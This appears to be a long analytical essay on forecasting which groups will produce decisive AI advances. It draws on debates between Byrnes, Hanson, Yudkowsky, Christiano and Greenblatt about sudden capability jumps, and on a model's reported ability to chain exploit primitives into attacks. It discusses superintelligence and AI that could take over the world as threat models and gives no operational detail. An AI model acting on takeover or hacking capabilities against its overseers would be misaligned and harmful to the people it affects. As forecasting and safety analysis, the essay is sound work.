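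Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by the model's ability to complete the remaining steps. The model could turn a vulnerability into an *exploit primitive*, a basic capability such as changing protected memory, and then combine several primitives into a complete attack. They call this a "step-change" over earlier models.

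Existing tests had become too easy to measure the jump. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in one standard set of hacking exercises on all ten attempts.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tracked AI models' cyber abilities since 2023, called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models." Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, whereas Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. According to The Decoder, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, but it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made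 a single jump.

At such rates, arriving a few months early makes a large difference. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, a model that appears six months ahead of that trend would have 2^(6 ÷ 4.7), or about 2.4, times the ability a forecaster expected.

If Anthropic's account is right, its AI gained hacking ability without a program aimed at it, but the advance did not come from outside in the other senses that matter to a regulator. Anthropic was one of the best-known developers in the world, and both it and a government institute were already testing for this ability. It would have counted as an expected by-product that arrived early in the survey of Japanese and American inventors. The advance also does not seem to have depended on Anthropic, because Axios reported in April that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model.

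A dangerous ability is harder to prevent when it is a by-product than when a program aims at it. A company can cancel a project to build hacking tools. But if a model learns to hack by getting better at programming, the company would have to give up some of that improvement, find a way to remove the hacking skill, or control who can use the model.

### When specialists already have the result

An unexpected result from an AI company may also be something specialists already knew. Suppose a company announces a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense against viruses that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but a university team in a program aimed at finding such systems has already found it and not published. The company would get the credit, as Stanford did for public-key cryptography while GCHQ's earlier work was secret. If the company's staff had also told the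 model where to search, the company's own result would have come from an aimed program too. Outsiders can seldom check whether specialists already had a result or whether staff directed the model toward it.

If Buckmaster had not posted his progress on the Navier-Stokes problem a few hours before OpenAI's announcement, many people might have assumed that only OpenAI was near a solution.

### Unexpected abilities and unexpected developers

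Nearly all of these advances came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which forecasters and regulators were already watching. They misjudged which abilities would emerge, or when. This error is easy to confuse with watching the wrong companies, but it needs a different remedy. Adding companies to a watch list doesn't help a forecaster who is already watching the right company but expects the wrong thing from it.

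The Riemann hypothesis shows how large the second error can be. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that it was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, so the possibility was hard to overlook. Yet shortly before the proof, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help. Expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Riemann, by the end of the year.

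One in ten events forecast at 10 percent should happen, so this event does not by itself make the forecast wrong. Mowshowitz also points out that many Metaculus users do not keep their predictions up to date, so the 2035 date was probably later than what people believed. But all the forecasts were years too late. Mowshowitz thinks people then overreacted. Within a week, a betting market's odds of someone settling P versus NP, an even harder problem about the limits of computation, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50.

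Suppose AI systems gain 20 important new abilities over some period, 19 of them at companies a forecaster is watching. If the forecaster expected only 8 of those 19 at roughly the right time, then 11 were missed or mistimed even though the forecaster was watching the right companies, and only one came from elsewhere. The real numbers are unknown, but in the cases from 2026, forecasters seem to have misjudged what a developer would produce, or when, more often than they overlooked the developer.

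The known cases come mostly from large companies, partly because those companies announce their successes and reporters cover them, whereas an unexpected ability in a small group's model might get little notice. The pattern may also be real, because abilities that come from general training tend to appear first in the strongest general models, which few organizations can afford to train. A cheaper way of getting the same abilities would weaken the link between these abilities and large companies.

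## Could a small group find a better approach

Before large language models existed, people were already arguing about whether AI has such a shortcut. The argument is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which could do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and *superintelligence*, which would far surpass people at nearly all of it. One side thinks a small team could find a missing idea and reach superintelligence before anyone else reacts. The other side expects many groups to get there together through a long series of improvements. Nobody knows what the missing idea is, or whether there is one, so the evidence is indirect.

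### Byrnes's case for a small group

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the fullest recent case that a small group could find a better approach. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, points out that people found companies and fly to the Moon without a smarter species keeping them on track. Some algorithm can therefore do such things, and Byrnes thinks it is fairly simple. He sees the human cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with brains of that one design invented farming, science and rockets.

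Byrnes calls the unknown principle a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and believes that language models lack it. Neuroscientists haven't found it. They have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and have built only toy simulations based on them.

Byrnes also expects the new approach to need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train an AGI from scratch, with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Tens of thousands of people and organizations worldwide could afford that. The guess rests on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

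Byrnes also thinks that once the new approach did anything impressive, between 0 and 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence, in two years at most. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes attributes the difference to language models learning by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities early but no clear way to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into reaching human level, and going past it would take little more. Until shortly before that point, the approach would look like a minor research topic with a few enthusiasts.

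Such an advance would probably come from outside the frontier developers, but from people who were trying to make it. Byrnes says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also expects a sudden jump, argued in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that it would come from an explicit AGI project, because AGI is easier to build on purpose than by accident. A small group could also work inside a frontier developer, in which case the advance would not come from outside at all.

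### Why nobody would have found it already

One objection is that someone would already have found an idea worth so much money. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcases and bats are weak evidence because few people were looking for those ideas, whereas thousands are looking for better AI. A closer parallel, also from Byrnes, is the study of cause and effect, where researchers stayed confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

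Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, to argue that a problem can stay open for a long time even if its solution turns out to be elegant. The 2026 proof doesn't undermine that argument, but it came from Anthropic, so the example now also suggests that a frontier developer might be the one to solve such a problem.

Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, like a search engine, and not to discover the new approach themselves. That is harder to believe after Claude found the central 3SUM algorithm without human input. But models that can make discoveries don't necessarily favor the companies that make them. Three academics used a commercial model to find their spanning-tree algorithm, and a small AI group could use one the same way.

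### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the size of innovations

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began debating sudden jumps in AI capability on a blog in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction of "a fast, local increase in capability", meaning one that would take weeks or hours and leave a single AI far ahead of everything else. *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011) says the main question is how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are, because one AI team could leave the world behind only if a few insights were enormously powerful.

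Hanson thinks such insights are rare. Researchers who study innovation have found that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that more widely useful innovations are rarer and need more supporting innovations. Intelligence applies to nearly every mental task, so a single idea that improved all of it would be extraordinary. Hanson adds that supposedly new AI designs usually rearrange old ones, and that most successes came when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously.

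In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture from its content, meaning everything it knows and can do. He compared minds to cities. Somebody could design a better New York and build it in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city's value lies mostly in the people and activities already in it. Likewise, he argued, an AI in a basement would start far behind a civilization that had been accumulating content for thousands of years.

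Yudkowsky answered by comparing people with chimpanzees, which have nearly the same brain areas and know some things that people don't, but don't do better than people in any science. He concluded that a small change in architecture had made an enormous difference at least once. He guessed that building AI would take about ten more insights the size of Pearl's. Hanson replied that what changed was probably the ability to share culture through language, and asked how many more changes like that could be left.

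Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing partly about whether a much better design exists and partly about whether one team would get it first. A team can get ahead only through an advantage its rivals lack. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers run far faster than neurons, but Hanson noted that everyone else has fast computers too.

Hanson's evidence is good for typical innovations but weaker for the largest, which are the ones a forecaster worries about. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that academic progress, measured by citations, does not come in large lumps in any field, although there are occasionally a few bigger advances. Citations also measure attention rather than capability. The transformer alone accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

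Language models have partly vindicated both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The models have a simple architecture, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but they got nearly all their content from human civilization, as Hanson said a machine would have to.

### Christiano's argument that weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different argument for gradual progress, which doesn't require every insight to be small. In a 2018 essay that he later debated with Yudkowsky, he wrote that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum would probably have bought an AI that could merely transform the world. Its owner would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors therefore have a strong reason to exploit a valuable approach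 while it is still weak, and their money brings in competitors.

Christiano accepts that jumps happen in neglected areas. He attributes DeepMind's sudden success at Go to a large laboratory taking over a problem from individual programmers. A single trick can also transform a weak project, but the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He expected investment in AI to grow so large that nobody could repeat what DeepMind did with Go.

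Yudkowsky objected that a system with 95 percent of the necessary parts may have almost none of the effect. For example, no earlier cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor, where a tiny improvement can raise the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces from 0.999 to 1.001. At 0.999, 100,000 neutrons dwindle to about 5 after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, they grow to about 2 billion.

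The Wright brothers, another of his examples, partly support each side. No earlier airplane had flown under control at even a fifth of their airplane's speed, and rivals took years to catch up. But the first flights lasted less than a minute and had little economic value, so people had time to improve airplanes before they changed the world.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would distinguish their views. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI from transforming the economy before the jump in capability came, so years of ordinary progress would not count against his view. This makes his view hard to refute while a refutation would still be useful.

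### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, applied Christiano's reasoning to a brain-like approach in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He expects the first versions to be inefficient, and he expects developers to combine them with language models and run them on enormous clusters. He thinks somebody would use a large cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

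Greenblatt also doubts that an idea will be quick to develop just because it is simple. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years of research. He also does not accept that a new approach would have to do without imitation. Developers could add human data to get useful results sooner, which would make the rise in capabilities more gradual.

He uses systems related to AlphaZero to estimate the gap between a skilled human player and a strongly superhuman one, which he puts at 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. From the Go results, he estimates that closing this gap would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that matches the best people in general, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, gaining 5.5 standard deviations would take 10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2), or nearly 40,000,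 times as much compute, far more than a small group could afford unless its methods were also improving quickly.

### How much improvement is left after the big idea

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree partly about whether researchers who have a good idea quickly get close to its best possible performance or keep finding large improvements for many years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Byrnes examined this question using the history of language models. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given result by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and engineering for particular hardware.

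As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and costs $73 to train. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

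If a new approach followed the same pattern, its inventors would soon be near its limits. Byrnes thinks a brain-like approach would reach that point even faster, because researchers could repeat small experiments quickly and would not need huge collections of text. He does not consider the analogy strong evidence.

Commenters challenged the estimate. One pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes's main source, had tested 6 innovations when the field had produced more than 40, including a training method called Muon that the commenter credited with a factor of 2. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covered only the period up to mid-2023 and was never meant to include later innovations. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5 to 10 after the criticism. A longer list of innovations doesn't by itself imply a much larger total gain, because the gains overlap.

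The same commenter noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on a common test as two openly documented families of models from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter credited better methods. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Either way, a leading company had an advantage that the other models' developers had not matched two years later.

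Christiano's view is close to Byrnes's on this point. Byrnes quotes a 2018 claim by Christiano that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly get near the state of the art in three years. That is 60 person-years, only twice Byrnes's upper limit for the last stretch to superintelligence. Christiano can still expect gradual progress, because if ideas come quickly once the hardware and data are available, many groups will have them at about the same time.

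### Alexander's argument that the leaders would catch up

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander assumes, for the sake of argument, that language models will never become AGI, and asks how long a replacement would take to arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In the usual version of the rule, the chance of waiting at least s more years is t/(t + s). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance that something as important arrives within three more years is 1 − 9/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five more years.

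The answer depends heavily on what counts as a new paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the reasoning methods of 2024. If we start from those, the rule gives a 25 percent chance of another such advance within eight months.

Alexander's argument about who would benefit does not depend on these dates. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier developer willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain. Alexander thinks these companies already have proposals for new paradigms but ignore them because language models are still improving. If that progress stopped, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives and then return to the old pace.

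An outsider could therefore invent the method, and a well-known company could still build the first powerful system with it. But Alexander's argument also implies that if the leaders won't risk a new paradigm while the old one works, a small group could be developing it in the meantime. And if Byrnes is right about the gaming card, the leaders' data centers would be much less of an advantage.

### How large the missing insight is

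If language models can become AGI as they are, there may be no missing insight to find. Byrnes proposes testing whether an AI can start a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He expects that language models will never pass. Language models' mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence that they aren't limited to existing human knowledge, since nobody had written down the 3SUM algorithm for Claude to imitate. Running a company is a different kind of task, with few answers that a computer can check. If a language model passed the test, Byrnes would lose his main reason for thinking a new paradigm is necessary, although a more efficient one might still exist.

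If someone finds a better approach, researchers can measure how large the insight was by removing the system's parts one at a time. Hanson's view predicts that no single part will account for most of the advantage, while Yudkowsky's predicts that one or two will.

### How much computing it needs

Byrnes and Greenblatt could both be roughly right about how much computing a brain-like system needs. Greenblatt suggests that early versions might be a thousand times less efficient than the human brain. If such a system eventually needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP, as Byrnes guesses, a version a thousand times less efficient would need 2 × 10^25, the same as GPT-4. A small group could then have the idea, but only a rich company could afford the first version that worked well.

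The Toronto network and the transformer, two past breakthroughs in AI, took little computing to develop, but turning either into a powerful general system took vastly more. The brain is the main evidence that such a system could need little computing, but nobody can say with any confidence how many FLOP the brain's activity is equivalent to.

Small experiments could provide an early answer. If an unfamiliar method improves steadily as researchers add chips, large companies will have a reason to scale it up. If it reaches human-level performance on a few chips, Byrnes's guess will look much more plausible.

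### How long it stays unnoticed

Byrnes says that the researchers he worries about experiment with toy models and publish their papers and code. Their work could still go unnoticed, because it will attract little money or attention until it does something language models can't, and language models can already do a great deal. Christiano expects investors to notice a promising competitor while it is still slightly worse than the best existing system.

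Some important advances were neglected at first, but others were not. Fleming's penicillin paper went largely unnoticed for years, whereas large companies were already using Hinton's methods before the Toronto result. AI today has far more researchers and investors than either field had, which supports Christiano's view, but most of them focus on language models.

A historical study could record when each new method first appeared in public, when a leading company first assigned people to it, and when it overtook the existing approach. If companies usually start work on a method years before it overtakes the old one, a new method is unlikely to rise without their noticing. The study would have to include methods that failed, because a company that assigns people to every method will always seem to have foreseen which ones would succeed.

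### Whether the leaders can copy it in time

Byrnes's scenario requires little research, which would help the leaders as well as the inventors. At his upper limit of 30 person-years, 15 people could do the work in two years. If a frontier developer learned of the method halfway through and the work divided perfectly, 300 people could do all of it in about five weeks. The work wouldn't divide perfectly, but even if 300 people got only as much done as 30, they would finish in a year, at about the same time as the inventors. At his lower limit, where a single training run goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, nobody would have time to copy the method.

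Leading AI groups have tended to copy advances successfully when they knew what to copy. Google quickly bought the Toronto group's company, and even followers with much less computing often catch up with a released model within months. But these systems had already been shown publicly to work, so the cases provide little evidence about a group that keeps its results secret or whose published work nobody takes seriously.

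Researchers could test this now with smaller advances by timing how long frontier developers take to reproduce a useful method after an outside group publishes it. If that usually takes weeks, the inventors will rarely stay ahead unless they keep the method secret or the final stretch is as short as Byrnes's lower limit.

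## Putting unexpected sources into a forecast

Byrnes and his critics haven't settled their argument, but a forecaster can express each side's view as a yearly rate at which groups that nobody is watching would make the advance in question. Even with an invented rate, the forecaster can see how much such groups should change a forecast and which other facts matter most.

### Two rates

Divide everyone who might make a particular decisive advance into the groups that forecasters are watching and the groups they aren't. Suppose the watched groups together would make it at a constant rate of w per year, and the unwatched groups at a constant rate of u. The chance that nobody has made it after t years is then:

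e^(−(w + u)t)

The median wait is the time at which this chance falls to one half, which is ln 2 ÷ (w + u). At every moment the chances of an unwatched and a watched success are in the ratio u to w, so the chance that the first success is unwatched is u ÷ (w + u), however long the wait. Multiplying that by the chance that anyone succeeds within T years gives the chance of an unwatched first success by then:

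u ÷ (w + u) × (1 − e^(−(w + u)T))

If watched groups succeed at an invented rate of w = 0.10 per year and unwatched groups at u = 0.02, a forecaster who considers only the watched groups would expect a median wait of 6.9 years. Including the unwatched groups shortens it to 5.8 years. The chance that an unwatched group succeeds first is one in six, and the chance that this happens within ten years is about 12 percent.

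A rate of 0.02 could come from 2,000 groups that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. No single group would deserve a forecaster's attention, but together they would bring the expected date forward by about a year.

### Dropping the assumptions

The example assumes that the rates stay constant, that the groups work independently and that whoever has the idea can also build the system. Changing these assumptions affects who makes the advance first more than it affects when the advance happens.

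| Change to the example | Median wait | Chance that an unwatched group is first within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 years | 12% |
| Only a fifth of outside ideas reach full effect without frontier-scale computing; the rest go unused | 6.7 years | 2.5% |
| The same, but leading companies adopt the rest at once | 5.8 years | 2.3% |
| The unwatched rate starts at 0.02 and doubles every three years | 5.0 years | 30% |

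If leading companies adopt the outside ideas that need large computers, one in six of the successful ideas still comes from outside. A forecaster who ignored outside ideas would usually be right about who builds the system, but would predict its arrival about a year too late.

The unwatched rate could rise if experiments became cheaper, or if commercial AI models helped small groups do research that used to need a large staff. It could fall if the computing needed to develop new methods keeps growing, as it has among the pretraining methods that Barnett cataloged. If both rates rise by the same proportion, the advance comes sooner but the unwatched share stays at one in six.

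Experts don't seem to expect a constant rate either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey that asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. A constant rate of 2.1 percent a year gives nearly the same overall chance and the same median, but puts the 25 and 75 percent dates at about 2037 and 2069. The experts' narrower range implies a rate that starts lower and rises.

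A forecaster's estimate of u should also change slowly as time passes. Suppose they think it equally likely that small groups have no chance and that their rate is 0.04 per year, for an average of 0.02. After ten years without a success, the average falls only to 0.016.

Groups don't work independently if they read one another's papers. Suppose an unwatched group publishes a promising method before building a full system. If leading companies then finish such a system at a rate of 2 per year and the inventors at a rate of 1 per year, the inventors finish first one time in three. That would cut the 12 percent chance to about 4 percent.

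The leaders may have more time to copy a method than these rates suggest. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took about a day to send a very short message and failed after three weeks. The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception, because a wartime government needed a working weapon quickly and in secret. Korzekwa presents this pattern and three others as impressions, and gives about a 50 percent chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

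### Sudden jumps in other technologies

The two-rate model gives the time until an advance but not how far it would jump ahead of the existing trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends, including bridge length, the power of explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a jump of 95 years. The investigation called a jump *large* if it was 100 years or more, and *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough that the break from it was unmistakable.

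The trends were far from a random sample. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, then looked for measures with usable data. The team therefore offers its results only as a loose upper bound.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress across 38 trends, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate from a separate look at 50 technologies. Twelve seemed to have had big jumps, and its author guessed that about four of these (8 percent of the sample) would meet AI Impacts' standard.

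These counts are hard to turn into a forecast for AI because the rate per year and the rate per data point give very different results. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, which gives a 1 percent chance of one in ten years. But 1.4 percent of new data points were such jumps, so a trend with 50 new data points in ten years would have a 51 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.986^50). The 1 percent figure is low partly because the sample includes long periods when little happened. The 51 percent figure is probably much too high for AI, because frequent measurements split progress into small steps.

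*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten large jumps, but nobody has tallied who made them. Governments or their armed forces were responsible for the first atomic bombs, the first intercontinental missile and the Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris in the First World War. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, already a famous engineer, designed the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. John Alcock and Arthur Brown were competing for a newspaper's prize when they flew a modified bomber on the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic.

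Cyrus Field comes closer to being an outsider. He led all five attempts to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, put in much of his own money and kept forming new companies after failures. Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years. But the attempts were public, so a forecaster could easily have noticed them.

The ten cases therefore include no clear example of an unwatched group causing a large jump, although Grace was not looking for one. Grace also credits each jump to whoever set the record. For explosives that was the Manhattan Project, but the chemists who discovered fission had a different aim.

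Famous advances from outside often caused no jump. Penicillin did not bring a jump in progress against American syphilis deaths, which began their fastest fall slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. The Toronto group's 2012 success in image recognition was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the contest had just two earlier years of results. Progress in computer chess, the only other AI trend in the sample, was smooth enough that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

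### Extrapolating from training compute

Large jumps were uncommon even in trends that people had suggested as likely examples of them, so extending the trend in AI capability with training compute is a reasonable starting point. But that trend already includes outside ideas, because leading companies have been adopting methods from universities for years, including the attention mechanism behind the transformer. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds the full rate of outside ideas counts some of them twice. The only ones to add are those that would improve on the past trend by more than usual or let a group succeed with much less computing.

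Even a very good idea may add only a few years of progress in a field that moves this fast. If better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the transformer would equal a little over six years of progress, too little to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. If the transformer is excluded from the trend, its gain would equal about 16 years. But not all of the gain arrived in 2017, because the estimate applies to the much larger models of 2023.

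Forecasters can predict some jumps by tracking a second technology that is improving but does not yet hold the record. Aircraft speeds rose for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because no plane could fly far enough. By the time planes had the range, they were much faster than ships. Grace thinks forecasters could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles produced in the same way, by noticing that rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds.

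A similar crossing could happen in AI. Suppose the established method scores 100 on some open-ended measure and doubles every two years, while an obscure one scores 1 and doubles every six months. The obscure method would take the lead in about 4.4 years, since 100 × 2^(t/2) equals 2^(2t) when t is about 4.4. Someone who recorded only the best score would see no sign of the obscure method before then.

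Early tests might not show that an obscure method will overtake the leading one if, like the transformer, it gains most at large scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers also need time to fit a new method to existing hardware. It concludes that overcoming the limits of today's AI could take many years if doing so requires a major conceptual breakthrough.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, also treats thresholds, such as the range needed to cross an ocean, as the most compelling argument for future jumps. But it predicts that thresholds will have little effect, because other technologies have them too and still rarely jump. At least three of Grace's ten cases involved a threshold, counting the critical mass of a nuclear weapon, but that doesn't show how often a technology jumps when it reaches one.

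A new method can also change the pace of later progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. After a ceramic broke the temperature record for superconductors in 1987, the rate of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterward.

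### Forecasts of who will be first

Some forecasting questions ask which developer will succeed. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, 34.6 percent, OpenAI 21.2 percent and Anthropic 18.2 percent. By June 2026, the three companies' combined share had risen from 74 to 81 percent, and "Other" had 10.5 percent, according to figures displayed beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*

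Those figures are enough for a rough version of the two-rate model. In June 2026, Metaculus users estimated that AGI would arrive in December 2032, about six and a half years later. If that is the median, the combined rate is ln 2 ÷ 6.5, or 0.107 a year. If we treat "Other" as the unwatched groups, their rate u is 0.011 a year, and there is a 7 percent chance that one of them is the first to reach AGI and does so within ten years.

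The calculation combines two questions that may define AGI differently, and only 78 people had answered the one about developers. "Other" could also include well-known companies that the question doesn't list, so the figure for groups that nobody is watching should be lower than 7 percent if these forecasters are otherwise right.

An older question, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), gives 76 percent to for-profit organizations, 15 percent to governments, 5 percent to the open-source community and 4 percent to universities. These categories don't separate watched from unwatched groups, because an unknown startup is a for-profit organization and a government program could be secret. With nonprofits and others included, the probabilities add up to 106 percent.

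Prediction markets often name the company in advance. The Information reports that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI in the following year. An unknown group could build AGI that year without changing how the bet pays out.

Timeline scenarios also tend to focus on the leaders. *AI 2027* follows a leading company whose AI systems speed up its own research until each generation helps build the next. That focus makes sense if research is fastest where the most computing is, but a scenario that follows one company can't provide the probability that a different kind of group succeeds with a different method.

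### How forecasters handled recent surprises

Scores for recent AI forecasts mostly measure how well people predicted what AI could do and when, not which developer would do it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. They did worse on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where they forecast 62 percent and the best score was 82 percent. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, a little over half the actual $30.4 billion.

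A benchmark question counts the best score from any developer, so it includes unexpected developers, while the revenue question covers only the three companies it lists. Neither kind of question shows whether forecasters gave unknown developers the right probability.

An earlier tournament had the same problem with timing. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in past forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. But both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*.

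The institute's 2026 panel may have repeated the error. The survey asked how long a programming task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts' median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours.

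A forecast can be right about an advance but wrong about its source, as a question about the Millennium Prize problems shows. The panel's experts and superforecasters gave AI about a 20 percent chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030. Dan Mayland said 40 percent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the biggest influence was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Press reports suggested that the problem was Navier-Stokes.

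OpenAI announced a solution to Navier-Stokes in September 2026, about 20 months after Hassabis's remark. Mayland's evidence had pointed to the right problem at nearly the right time, but to the wrong company. That mistake didn't count against his forecast because the question wasn't about which company would solve the problem.

Mayland also noticed that the question depended on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution, so he gave just 2 percent for 2027. That low forecast reflects the prize rules more than AI, and it would be a mistake to estimate a yearly rate of advances from it.

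There is much less evidence from scored forecasts about advances by unexpected developers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how R1 shocked investors, but a fall in share prices doesn't show how likely investors had thought such a release was. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). General benchmarks don't measure the hacking abilities Amodei was talking about, so the release doesn't show that his estimate was wrong.

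### Figures that could stand in for the unwatched rate

Several published figures could help a forecaster choose u, but each measures something else.

| Published figure | What it measures | Why it is not u |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% for "Other" on Metaculus | Chance that an unlisted developer builds the first AGI | Forecasters may be watching some of those developers |
| 31 to 44% of the methods in Barnett's catalog | Share of published pretraining methods from outside the recognized leaders | Most are small improvements, and many came from known groups |
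| About a quarter of patented inventions in the survey of inventors | Inventions that were by-products of other work | The inventors often worked for well-known companies |
| 38% of the historic inventions in Potter's sample | Inventions with a successful or nearly successful rival | The rival may have been watched, unwatched or neither |
| 0.1% a year in the trends AI Impacts studied | Large, robust jumps by anyone | It does not separate makers by whether anyone was watching them |

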